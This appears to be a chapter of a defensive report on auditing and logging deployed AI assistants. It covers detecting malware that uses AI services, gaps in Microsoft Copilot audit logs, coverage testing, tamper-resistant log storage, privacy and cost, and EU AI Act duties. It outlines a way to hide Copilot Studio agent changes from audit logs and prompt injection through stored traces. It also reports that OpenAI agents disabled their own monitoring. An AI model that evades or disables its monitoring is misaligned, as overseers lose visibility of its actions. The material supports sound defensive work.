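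For a campaign like GTG-1002, the first five rows of the victim's column would be empty because the attackers' own systems made the model calls. The column would contain only the effects on the victim's machines, which might not reveal that the attackers had used an LLM.

### An inventory of approved model traffic

Microsoft's list of programs that contact OpenAI is most useful when the company knows which ones should be there. An inventory of approved model traffic would record, for each use:

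- the program and the machines it runs on
- the model service it contacts
- the account or key it uses
- the person responsible for it

The company with the office assistant might list one server that runs the assistant, plus the laptops of developers who use a coding agent. A Visual Studio utility on an accountant's computer that contacts the same service every day, including Sundays, would then stand out.

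Encrypted traffic to a popular AI service proves very little unless defenders know which process sent it. In a hypothetical company, 3,000 machines contact OpenAI on a normal day and two of them have a backdoor. An alert based only on the destination would flag all 3,000. If the inventory accounts for all but 12 machines, and the two infected ones are among those 12, an analyst can examine all 12 in a morning. Any large company that uses a popular AI service will face a similar problem.

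The list of AI service addresses has to cover more than one provider. Microsoft's query searches only for OpenAI's API address, so it would miss PROMPTSTEAL's requests to Hugging Face and anything sent to Gemini. A list of well-known AI services also won't include a relay's address. A phone infected with PROMPTSPY might use a mobile network that the company can't monitor.

QUIETVAULT is harder to detect because it uses AI tools already installed on the victim's machine. The program, the destination and possibly the account would all be approved, so the company would need to know what started the tool. Employees normally open a coding agent from a terminal or an editor, so an unfamiliar script launching one should trigger an alert. A backdoor like SesameOp, loaded into an approved program, would similarly appear in the results under that program's name. Detecting it requires the kind of search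 that led Microsoft to SesameOp.

A company can make the inventory stricter by sending all approved model traffic through its own gateway and blocking direct connections. A gateway that accepts only the company's keys would reject requests from a backdoor that uses another account's key. This would have cut off SesameOp's relay. It wouldn't stop malware that steals an approved key, and the attacker could still move the relay to another popular web service.

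### Where provider-side monitoring stops

Each provider sees only the activity on its own service. Anthropic says that its view of GTG-1002 was limited to the use of Claude, and the French-speaking hacktivist compared findings from several models. If an attacker plans with one service and writes code with another, each provider can observe only part of the attack.

In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported an attack tool for a previously unknown software flaw and concluded with high confidence that an AI model had helped find and exploit the flaw. The group didn't believe the attackers had used Gemini, so it had no prompts to read. It relied on the style of the code, which had tutorial-like comments and an invented severity score. Such clues can suggest that a model wrote the code, but they don't identify the account that used the model, and an attacker could remove them.

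Providers cannot monitor attackers who run a model on their own hardware. Anyone can download an open-weight model, whose maker publishes the trained parameters, and run it without an account that a provider could examine or ban. PROMPTSTEAL used an open-weight model, Qwen2.5-Coder, through Hugging Face. If its operators had run the model on their own server, Hugging Face would have had no record of the requests.

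At least some criminals still preferred commercial models in early 2026. The sellers of the Xanthorox toolkit advertised it as a custom, self-hosted AI for cyberattacks. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that it actually ran on several commercial products, including Gemini, and disabled the associated accounts. But providers are much more likely to discover attackers who use their services than those who don't, so published cases probably understate how often attackers host their own models.

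If malware needs to contact a self-hosted model from the victim's machine, it has to connect to the attacker's server. That connection stands out more than one to a popular AI service, and defenders can block it without interrupting anyone's work. An attacker who uses the model only on his own computers, as GTG-1002 used Claude, avoids this problem, and the victim then has to detect the intrusion from its effects.

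## Testing whether the logs are complete

An investigator who finds no record of an event in an audit log can safely conclude that it did not happen only if the log would have recorded it. Vendors publish lists of the events their products are meant to record, and customers can test whether the products do so. In 2025, outsiders found two Microsoft products whose logs did not include everything listed in the documentation.

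### Missing file records in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft tells customers that Copilot's audit records include references to the files Copilot opened to answer a prompt. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* reports that Copilot sometimes summarised a file without leaving any such reference. Zack Korman of Pistachio, a security training company, noticed the problem on July 4, 2025, while trying to generate log entries to test a feature of his company's product. He then found that he could cause it deliberately, with any file. An employee about to join a competitor could have read confidential documents this way, and ordinary users could have caused the same gap by accident.

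When Copilot reads a file for a user, the log normally records a Copilot interaction, not a file access by that user. Korman thinks this is correct, since the user never opened the file directly, but it means an investigator depends on one entry. The chat history wasn't a reliable substitute, because Copilot had shortened Korman's and he could no longer show an example of the accidental failure.

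Korman reported the flaw immediately, and Microsoft told him on August 2 that a full fix would arrive on August 17. Microsoft rated the flaw "important" rather than "critical". It also declined to issue a CVE, the public identifier that security teams use to track a flaw, because customers had nothing to install. On August 14, Microsoft told him that it did not plan to disclose the flaw to customers.

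The public evidence comes mainly from Korman, who quotes some of Microsoft's replies. The AI Incident Database entry *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Allegedly Allowed File Access Without Audit Log Entry* lists only his article as a source. Korman later learned that Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, had disclosed the same problem a year earlier, so the gap may go back to 2024.

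The fix could improve only new records. In a log from before August 18, 2025, an entry showing that Copilot read a file is good evidence that it did, but a missing entry is weak evidence that it didn't. A hospital that used such a log to rule out access to a patient's file should reopen the question. Most of the original records have passed Microsoft's default retention periods, so the problem mainly affects exported copies and conclusions people have already drawn from the logs. A company that keeps such copies should mark the affected dates, because a future investigator is unlikely to know about a flaw that Microsoft never announced to customers.

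### Missing administrative events in Copilot Studio

For Copilot Studio, Microsoft lists 21 types of event that arise when people build and manage agents, such as creating an agent or changing its name. It collects them by default for all customers. Knowles (2026), in *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio*, describes how the monitoring company Datadog tested some of them in August 2025. Datadog's researchers created an agent, changed its settings, shared it and published it. After 30 minutes the log showed the agent's creation and a general API event. After 24 hours, four documented types of event were still missing:

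- a change to the agent's authentication, which determines whether users must sign in
- a change to its App Insights logging, which can include the agent's conversations
- sharing the agent with other users
- publishing a new version

Someone with permission to edit an agent could have combined these gaps by opening the agent to anonymous users and switching off its conversation logging. The audit log would have shown neither change. The usual record of a conversation with a Copilot agent requires a signed-in user, so the anonymous conversations would have been missing too. Knowles presents this as a possible attack and doesn't report that anyone carried it out.

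Microsoft reproduced the gaps, rated them "important" and fixed them by October 5. Datadog confirmed on October 15 that all four events were appearing. Datadog had also reported a fifth event, but Microsoft replied that this one was working as intended and corrected the documentation. A mismatch can therefore be an error in the documentation rather than in the log.

On November 13, Datadog found that the authentication and App Insights events had failed again. The same steps produced them occasionally or not at all. Microsoft said in December that another fix was in development, but on March 2, 2026, it said its engineers could not reproduce the problem. Datadog reported eight days later that both events were still unreliable.

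Both companies could be right, since an intermittent fault may depend on the customer's account or on which server handles the request. *Copilot Studio Auditing* (sachinajjaplar, 2026), a post on Microsoft's user forum, reports a separate test in which changing an agent's authentication produced an event for a changed icon. This is only one forum post, but it suggests that Copilot Studio may sometimes record an action under the wrong name.

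Datadog sells security monitoring, and its article promotes its own alerts for Copilot Studio. It therefore has a commercial reason to publicise gaps in Microsoft's logs, though Microsoft confirmed the original four. The finding also exposes a weakness in Datadog's own product. Its alert *Microsoft 365 Copilot Studio agent authentication modified* depends on one of the two unreliable events, so it can't fire when Microsoft fails to record the change. The article's advice on searches describes these two events as "now logging correctly", which contradicts its main finding and may be left over from an earlier draft.

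### A coverage test

Datadog's method works for any product with a documented list of events, including a company's own office assistant:

1. List every documented event with its exact name and any stated exceptions. For the office assistant, the list would include each tool call, memory write and approval that its developers say they record.
2. Perform each action in a test account, one at a time, and write down when.
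3. Wait out the stated delay. Microsoft's *Search the audit log* gives 60 to 90 minutes as typical for core services such as Exchange and Teams. Other services may take longer, and Microsoft guarantees no time for any of them.
4. Search for each event by name, then search for everything the test account did in that period. The second search would find an authentication change recorded as a new icon.
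5. Divide the number of event types that appeared reliably by the number tested. This is the coverage.
6. Repeat the test on a schedule and after updates.

In the third step, the tester has to choose how long to wait before counting an event as missing. Microsoft published a table of delays until April 2022, then replaced it with the present wording, according to michev.info's *Microsoft 365/Azure AD audit logs and reports latency data*. Datadog's 24 hours is a sensible choice for a service with no promised time, because a shorter wait would risk reporting late events as missing.

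The table applies the fifth step to Datadog's results.

| Event | August 2025 | October 2025 | November 2025 to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authentication changed | Missing | Recorded | Unreliable |
| App Insights logging changed | Missing | Recorded | Unreliable |
| Agent shared | Missing | Recorded | Recorded |
| Agent published | Missing | Recorded | Recorded |
| Coverage | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

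The zero covers only the four events that failed; Copilot Studio did record the agent's creation. A company that wants a figure for the whole product has to test all 21 events. It should also list the missing events beside the figure, since an unlogged icon change matters far less than an unlogged authentication change.

One attempt per event is not enough to find an intermittent fault. If the log misses an event half the time, a single attempt has a 50 per cent chance of being logged, but five attempts have only about a 3 per cent chance of all being logged. To have a 95 per cent chance of catching a rarer fault that loses one event in ten, the tester needs 29 attempts, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. A script can easily make this many attempts for a setting that it can switch back and forth.

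The test should check what each record contains as well as whether it exists. In Microsoft's tables of audit fields for Copilot Studio, the only mandatory field is the organisation's ID, so a record could follow the documented format and still lack the user, the time and the agent. In the Microsoft 365 Copilot case, heise online's *AI assistant* describes the result as an empty log entry. A test that only counted entries might have missed this problem.

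Varying the requests also matters because people can ask an assistant for the same file in countless ways, whereas a button in an administration page does the same thing every time. A nightly test that always used the same sentence could easily have missed the flaw Korman found. A better test would use a large set of ordinary requests, with different wording, file types and answer formats, and check that every answer based on a file has a record naming that file.

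A search can miss records even when the log is complete. Microsoft's audit search returns nothing if the name of an operation is slightly wrong. Datadog's name for the App Insights event begins with `BotUpdateOperation-`, but the name in Microsoft's current list doesn't, so an exact search for one could miss the other. In 2024, Practical 365's *Purview Audit Standard Searches Still Malfunctioning* reported that one common form of the search command returned only 120 records, without a warning, when many more matched. Microsoft (2026) has since announced a field that shows whether the command is still retrieving records. A tester can check the search by creating a known number of events, say 500, and counting how many it returns.

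Companies need to repeat the test, because one that tested only in October would have believed its coverage was complete even after it had fallen by half. Cloud services also change without any action by the customer. Microsoft was adding new agent-management events to the same audit log between late October and mid-November, around the time coverage fell (Microsoft, 2025). No evidence connects the two, but a change of that kind is a good reason to run the test again.

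The test schedule also determines how much of the log is in doubt after a failure. Datadog's last successful test was on October 15 and its next reported failure was on November 13, so the fault could have begun at any time in the 29 days between them. With daily tests, the period in doubt would have been about a day. The company should keep the dated test results with the logs, so that an investigator can tell whether an event's absence from a particular day's log is evidence that it did not happen.

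### Changed settings, dropped events and independent logs

A coverage test in a separate test account can pass even when someone has switched off logging in the real account. For instance, an administrator can turn off a company's whole Microsoft audit log. Microsoft provides a command that shows whether the log is on, but the administrator has to run it in Exchange Online PowerShell because the same command always returns "False" in another Microsoft tool.

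In 2024, Microsoft began logging when auditing is switched on or off, and an alert on that event is easy to set up. But the event could go missing like any other, so reading the settings directly is safer. A script could export each agent's authentication and logging settings once a day and compare them with an approved copy. This would have revealed the changes in Datadog's example without any audit event, unless someone made a change and reversed it between two exports.

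Records can also disappear on the way to storage. Agent 365, Microsoft's service for managing AI agents, accepts OpenTelemetry records over the web, and Microsoft warns developers that "A 200 OK is not proof of ingestion." If nobody in the customer's organisation has the right licence, the service returns a success code and reports no rejected spans, but shows no data. Microsoft advises waiting about five minutes and then searching for the records.

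Heavy traffic can cause logs to lose some of their content. According to Splunk's *System limits for AI Agent Monitoring*, the product removes conversation details from spans once a customer exceeds a limit on AI spans per minute. The number of spans would look normal, but the text an investigator needs would be missing. Sematext's *Trace Data Limits* describes a more helpful design, which also drops data above its limits but shows users how many spans it dropped.

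An application can make losses visible by numbering its records. If the office assistant sends records 1 to 10,000 and the store holds 9,940, the missing numbers show roughly when the other 60 were lost. The application has to assign the numbers before any filter or sampler runs. It can also send a harmless record every few minutes, so that operators can tell a broken connection from a period of no activity.

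The company can find some omissions by reading the documentation. According to Microsoft, Copilot Studio's automatic telemetry covers only signed-in sessions. It leaves out agents that serve several organisations and agents with names longer than 42 characters, and it shortens large tool arguments. The company should compare these exclusions with its list of agents, then rename the affected ones or monitor them another way.

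Comparing two independent logs can reveal gaps that nobody thought to test for. Microsoft acknowledges in a support article that its audit log shows only some of the agents people create, and directs customers to tables in Power Apps, a related Microsoft product, to see who created an agent. An agent that appears in those tables but not in the audit log is one such gap.

The company can compare the office assistant's traces with the mail server's list of sent messages. Suppose the server lists 212 messages from the assistant in a week and the traces contain 209 calls to the mail-sending tool. Either three traces are missing or, more urgently, something else used the assistant's mail credential. A trace with no matching message is more likely to indicate a failed delivery. The company has to match individual messages by ID, because a missing trace and a failed delivery would cancel out in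 the totals.

The two logs must come from separate sources. Microsoft's admin centre, Defender and Purview can all display the telemetry that Copilot Studio sends to Agent 365. If Copilot Studio never sends a record, it will be missing from all three. Agents from other companies raise a similar problem, since Microsoft says that Agent 365 receives only what their developers choose to send. For those agents, logs from the mail server or a gateway are a better check than a second dashboard.

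### Keeping the log outside the system's control

An attacker who takes over the office assistant, through a hidden instruction or a stolen credential, can use whatever powers it has. If the assistant can change its own logging, the attacker can switch off the logging before doing anything else. The investigator may then see that the records stop but cannot learn what followed. If the assistant can also edit old records, even those from before the attack lose much of their value. Agents can also weaken monitoring without an attacker. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had weakened safety monitoring while carrying out tasks.

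The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has long applied this reasoning to people. CSF Tools' *AU-9(4): Access by Subset of Privileged Users* reproduces NIST's rule that only a chosen subset of privileged users should manage audit logging, because privileged users who are themselves subject to an audit could block the logging or alter the records. Copilot Studio's Editor role carried this risk, since Editors could both change an agent and turn off its App Insights logging.

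With separation, the office assistant's credential could add records to the log store but not change or delete them. The store would run on a different system with different administrators. According to myctrl.tools' *AU-9(2) Store On Separate Physical Systems Or Components*, NIST's reason is that an attacker who compromises the audited system then doesn't automatically get the records too. The logging settings need the same protection, because a rule that discards every span from the mail-sending tool would do as much damage as deleting those spans later. CSF Tools' *03.03.08* shows that NIST counts these settings as audit information.

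Coding agents need extra care because the logging may be part of the code they edit. An agent asked to simplify a program could remove the lines that send its records. The company can require a person to approve changes to the logging code, or put the recorder outside the agent's process, as AgentSight does. An outside recorder helps only if the agent lacks the administrator rights to stop it.

Open Security Architecture lists two further NIST options, write-once storage and cryptographic protection. A common form of cryptographic protection is a hash chain, in which the store computes each record's hash from the record's text and the previous hash. Changing one record changes the correct hash for every later record. An attacker with full control of the store could recompute them all, so the store should regularly send its latest hash to a system run by someone else. A recomputed chain would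 no longer match that copy. Neither option can reveal that a record never reached the store, which happened in both Microsoft cases, so the team in charge of the log still has to run the coverage test.

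## Storing and sharing the records: privacy, cost and legal duties

A full trace of the invoice theft contains five suppliers' emails, an employee's request and the details of a confidential file. The company's other traces contain similar material from everyone who uses the assistant. Investigators can use this detail to explain an attack, but it also makes the trace store worth stealing. An engineer with access to the store can also read whatever the assistant retrieved from the payroll folder or a director's mailbox, even though permissions in the original systems stop the engineer from opening either.

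Some records contain credentials that an intruder could use, because employees paste passwords into prompts and tools return configuration files with access keys in them. Uber's sensor, which copied prompts and tool results from laptops, must have collected many of the credentials it warned about.

In January 2025, the security company Wiz found that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had left a log database open to the internet without a password. The database held more than a million log entries, including users' chat messages and secret keys. Anyone who found the address could query it directly, so guardrails on the model could not have prevented the exposure. DeepSeek closed the database after Wiz reported it.

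Attack text can also stay dangerous after the application stores it. If an analyst asks an LLM to summarise last week's traces, the supplier's hidden instruction enters the context of a second model, which may be able to read every trace in the company. An assistant that searches logs should therefore have no tool for sending data out. Zhang and colleagues also list tampering with telemetry among the ways to poison an application's live data, which matters if the application learns from its own records.

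### What each protection costs an investigator

Companies can protect the text in several ways, but each would have given the investigator of the invoice theft less evidence.

| Choice | What it protects | What the investigator could lose |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction | Names, addresses and passwords that the software recognises | The recipient's address, which links the outgoing message to email 4 |
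| Hashing | Text that is hard to guess | The wording of the instruction, and any copy that differs by one character |
| Metadata only | Nearly all prompts and files | The difference between the theft and an email the employee asked for |
| Random sampling | The text of the discarded traces | Usually the whole trace |
| Short retention | Everything older than the limit | An attack that the company discovers late |
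| Separate encrypted storage | Content, if someone breaks into the ordinary logs | Quick searches, or everything if the company loses the key |
| Restricted access | Content, from curious staff and stolen logins | Time, while someone approves the request |

Redacted records can still show the link to email 4 if the application replaces each address with a keyed hash, a code computed from the address and a secret key. The same address always produces the same code, so the investigator can see, without reading either address, that the recipient's code also appears in email 4. The match fails if the redaction software doesn't recognise an address, for example because an attacker has spelled it out in words for the model to reassemble.

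The secret key matters because an ordinary hash of a short, predictable value is easy to reverse. There are only ten billion ten-digit phone numbers, and a modern graphics card can hash them all within seconds and look for a match.

Passwords are the easiest sensitive data to keep out of the records, because an investigator rarely needs to read one. The application can replace each password with a keyed hash before storage, and the hash is enough to identify which password the company must change.

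How long to keep traces is harder to decide. The attackers behind SesameOp had been in their victim's network for several months when Microsoft found the backdoor, so a company that kept traces for 30 days would have lost the beginning of a similar attack. A reasonable compromise is to keep full content for 30 days and metadata for a year, and to preserve the content of any trace that raised an alert or sent a file outside the company. This would still lose the source of an attack that stays dormant in the assistant's memory for 60 days, which the company could prevent by keeping each trace for as long as any memory entry created during it exists.

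If the company keeps traces in separate encrypted storage, it can give each trace its own key and delete the trace, including backup copies, by destroying the key. But detectors can't search encrypted text, so they have to run before encryption or have access to the keys. Encryption also does little against a thief with a valid login, because the system will decrypt the text for them as usual. The company therefore needs to limit who can open traces and keep a record of who did.

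### Storing a million calls a day

A busy application might make a million model calls a day. If each involves 20,000 tokens, counting context and response, and a token takes up about 4 bytes, the text comes to:

1,000,000 × 20,000 × 4 bytes = 80 billion bytes, or 80 GB a day

Over six months this adds up to about 14.6 TB before compression. At an assumed 2 cents per gigabyte per month, storing that much text would cost about $290 a month. Making it searchable usually costs more. A log-search service that charged $1 for each gigabyte it took in would cost about $29,000 a year.

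Most of this text is repetition, because an agent sends its whole context again with every call. If the first call of a task has *a* tokens and each later call adds *b*, a task with *n* calls sends:

*na* + *bn*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens

If the first of *n* calls contains *a* tokens and each later call adds *b* more, an application that stores each message once, with an ordered list of message IDs for each call, has to keep only *a* + *b*(*n* − 1) tokens. This total grows in proportion to the number of calls, while the total for storing every call in full grows with the square of that number.

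Suppose the million calls come from 50,000 tasks of 20 calls each. If the first call in each task has 10,500 tokens and each later call has 1,000 more than the one before, the average is still 20,000 tokens per call.

| What the application stores | Tokens per task | Total per day |
|---|---|---|
| Every call in full | 400,000 | 80 GB |
| Each message once per task | 29,500 | 5.9 GB |
| The same, with 8,000 tokens of shared instructions and tool descriptions stored once for all tasks | 21,500 | 4.3 GB |

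The lists of IDs would add less than 1 GB, so the last design needs about 5 GB a day, a sixteenth of the original amount. The investigator can still use the lists to rebuild each context exactly.

Putting the current time in the application's system instructions can undo much of this saving, because every call then has a slightly different version and the store keeps them all. Removing the time before storage would fix the duplication but spoil a later replay, so it is better to record the time as a separate message.

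Sharing messages between traces also complicates deletion. If 300 traces refer to one retrieved document, removing it leaves a gap in all of them. If each trace instead has its own encryption key, the traces can no longer share one copy. A company could still share the standing instructions, which contain no personal data, and encrypt everything else separately for each task. In the example, this keeps the full saving.

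### What practitioners told NIST

Few agreed practices exist to guide these choices. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) collects the difficulties of monitoring AI systems in use. NIST published it in March as NIST AI 800-4.

The researchers held three online workshops in April and May 2025. The first two had 33 specialists from federal agencies and 26 outside experts, and the third had 157 people from NIST's AI Consortium. These add up to 216, but the total in an appendix is over 250, and NIST puts the number of outside experts at about 200. The researchers also reviewed 87 papers, starting with 23 and adding others through citations and participants' suggestions. Two reviewers then sorted the workshop statements by theme.

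This method is good at identifying problems, but it can't show how common or harmful they are. Nobody recorded the workshops, so the quotations come from notes. Security also took up a smaller share of the discussion than of the papers.

Participants described "a lack of standards to monitor post-deployment monitoring against", and some said it was often unclear what to monitor. One wanted a common security monitoring layer that would work across providers. Participants also didn't know where to report a model's behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary software flaw.

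Logs scattered over many machines were another difficulty. Rao and colleagues cite research on multi-agent systems, where communication delays make it impossible to record every agent's state at the same instant. An investigator can therefore see events in the wrong order. If the mail server's clock runs two seconds slow, the invoice may appear to leave before the model's call to send it. Records that link each action to the call that requested it don't depend on synchronized clocks.

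A participant asked how to check a system's reliability from its logs without exposing its users. The papers suggest that the usual methods don't fully protect users. Metadata isn't anonymous, because timestamps and activity details can help identify someone even when the record contains no name. In one collection of chatbot conversations, software that looks for personal information missed most of the sensitive material in sexually explicit stories. A redaction tool built to find names and account numbers would similarly struggle to detect an employee's description of an illness.

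### Evidence divided between companies

According to one paper in the NIST review, "developers, hosts and providers have only partial information". In the invoice theft, the deployer has the mailbox and the tool results. The provider knows which version of the model answered and whether its own filters flagged the text, and it sometimes has the full reasoning when the deployer received only a summary.

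Several companies may hold parts of the record. A firm might buy its assistant from a software vendor, which calls a model through a cloud host. If the vendor keeps traces for a year but the host deletes its records after 30 days, an investigator who starts 40 days after an incident can't learn what the host's filters did. Questions that need every company's records can be answered only until the shortest retention period ends.

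Even companies willing to share their records may be unable to. Rao and colleagues quote a warning that activity logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent, and that providers may have promised business customers not to disclose their logs. Participants added that companies have little incentive to report incidents.

The deployer can settle some of this in a contract before an incident. It could ask for an ID for every response, stored by both sides, a fixed retention period, and a promise to preserve named records within a day of a request. Both sides could then compare IDs, times and filter results without exchanging prompts.

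### Black-box access

Someone with black-box access to a model can send it inputs and read its outputs, but can't examine its training data, parameters or internal activity. Most deployers and outside auditors have only this kind of access.

Testing from outside is bad at finding rare behaviour. If a model follows one type of hidden instruction in one request out of 100,000, an auditor who sends 10,000 randomly chosen requests has about a 90 per cent chance of missing it. A planted trigger phrase is even harder to find, because the auditor would have to guess it. Outsiders also can't easily confirm that they are testing the version of the model involved in an incident, or distinguish the model's behaviour from the effects of the provider's filters.

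Rao and colleagues describe an experiment in which several teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on having samples of the training data, and the team without them failed. This is one experiment, and it concerned data more than the model's internal activity, but it suggests that skill doesn't fully make up for missing access.

Records can be shared through on-site visits, like METR's to OpenAI, instead of being made fully public. These visits suit a major incident, but they don't help a deployer that has had an invoice stolen.

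### A standard interface for monitoring

Bregkou and Buker (2024) proposed a common interface for observing model services in *Enhancing AI Reliability*, written for the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. They described two hooks, or points at which the service sends out a copy of its data. `OnPrompt()` captures each prompt and `OnOutput()` captures each response, with optional information about the context. The service sends the copies separately from its normal traffic, so the user doesn't have to wait for the monitoring system.

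They argue that proxies and firewalls, which sit in the path of the traffic, are awkward to deploy and may not keep up as models grow more complex. A common interface would also let a security team write one set of rules for several providers. Such an interface could be most valuable for agents that run entirely in a provider's cloud, like the one in ShadowLeak.

The proposal has weaknesses that Bregkou and Buker don't discuss. If the copy arrives after the response, it can trigger an alarm but can't stop the email from being sent. Prompts and outputs alone don't show what a tool did, so the optional information would have to include tool calls and the source of each passage. Anyone who stole the credentials for the interface could read the company's conversations as they happened. The customer would also be relying on the provider to send everything, and the missing Copilot records show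 that a provider's records can be incomplete.

Extending the interface to the model's internal workings raises a different objection. Attribution methods such as CausalArmor need token probabilities, but Zhang and colleagues list the scores behind them as a route for leaking training data. They also list extraction through an API as a way to steal a model. A provider could instead run the attribution itself. The deployer would submit a recorded call and name a passage, and the provider would return a single score for it. This would reveal much less about the model, though an attacker could still learn something from enough queries, and the deployer would have to trust the provider's result.

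The case for sharing text and tool calls with the customer seems strong, since they are the customer's own data. Routinely giving wider access to the model's internals is harder to justify, and reasonable people disagree about how much access auditors need.

### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires logs only for systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI used for certain sensitive purposes, such as screening job applicants, or as a safety component in some regulated products. The Act would probably not require logs for an assistant that only summarises supplier mail.

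The Act also defines "provider" differently from the way engineers usually use the word. Under the Act, a provider is anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into use under their own name. If a company builds a recruitment tool on another firm's model, the company is therefore the tool's provider, and the firm that runs the model is a supplier. If the company uses the tool itself, it is also the deployer.

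Three articles divide up the work:

| Article | Who must act | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Monitor the system, and keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months |

Article 19 of the EU AI Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, and the European Commission's *Article 26* require logs to be kept for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Other laws, especially data protection law, can change that period. Banks and other financial institutions keep these logs as part of their existing regulatory records. Employers must also tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

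Because the duty covers only logs "under its control", a deployer of hosted software may have nothing to keep if all the logs are on the vendor's servers. Articles 19 and 26 do not seem to cover the records of a model supplier that is neither provider nor deployer of the finished system. Article 25 partly fills this gap by requiring the supplier and the system's provider to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) made breaches of this requirement punishable by fines.

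The same law postponed the logging duties, which do not yet apply. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), it took effect on July 27, 2026, days before the original deadline of August 2. The dates are now:

- **December 2, 2027:** systems that are high-risk because of their use, which Annex III of the Act lists
- **August 2, 2028:** systems that are high-risk because they belong to a regulated product under Annex I
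- **August 2, 2030:** the last date for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older ones

Other systems in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, so a company could run an old recruitment tool for years without these logs. The amendment also moved machinery to a list of products to which the three articles don't directly apply. For the remaining Annex I products, the Commission may limit Articles 12 and 19 where other product law gives equal protection, but it can't limit the deployer's duties in Article 26.

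### Whether the law requires prompts

The Act contains no general duty to keep prompts or responses. The European Commission's *Article 12* refers to "events" relevant to identifying risks or substantial changes to the system, helping the provider track its performance after sale, and helping the deployer monitor it. It mentions input data only for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that match faces in a crowd against a watchlist. These systems' logs must include the input that led to a match, the database searched, the times of use and the people who checked the result.

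A provider may still need to log some content to meet those purposes. If an applicant's CV contained a hidden instruction to rank it first, a log of times and token counts would look normal. The provider could record a classifier's warning instead of the text, but only if the classifier had detected the instruction.

A technical standard should eventually give more detail. *AI trustworthiness framework*, a draft from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), says that logs must allow a "sufficient account of how the system was functioning". An authority or the provider should be able to use the logs to check that the system was the approved version and was operating within its intended purpose. Under the draft, the provider decides how much detail this requires. Where harm would be irreversible, the provider must keep logs until someone can identify the harm and find its cause, which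 could be much longer than six months.

The draft standard defines harm as injury to people's health or interference with their fundamental rights. Damage to property counts only if it can lead to one of these. The theft of an ordinary invoice might therefore fall outside the events a provider has to plan for, unless it contained personal data. A company could follow the standard and still lack the records it needs to investigate fraud.

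The standard isn't final and is listed for publication on May 30, 2027, about six months before the first deadline. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reports that a related international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, was also unfinished but had reached its final draft by June 2026.

Security guidance recommends logging for a wider range of systems. Under the UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, published in January 2025, operators should log system and user actions to support investigations and help fix vulnerabilities. The code isn't limited to high-risk uses, so it would cover the office assistant. The NSA's guidance on the Model Context Protocol goes further and recommends logging the exact parameters of tool calls, which are content. Singapore has been preparing a technical reference on the security of LLM applications, from which Zhang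 and colleagues took their fourteen threat categories.
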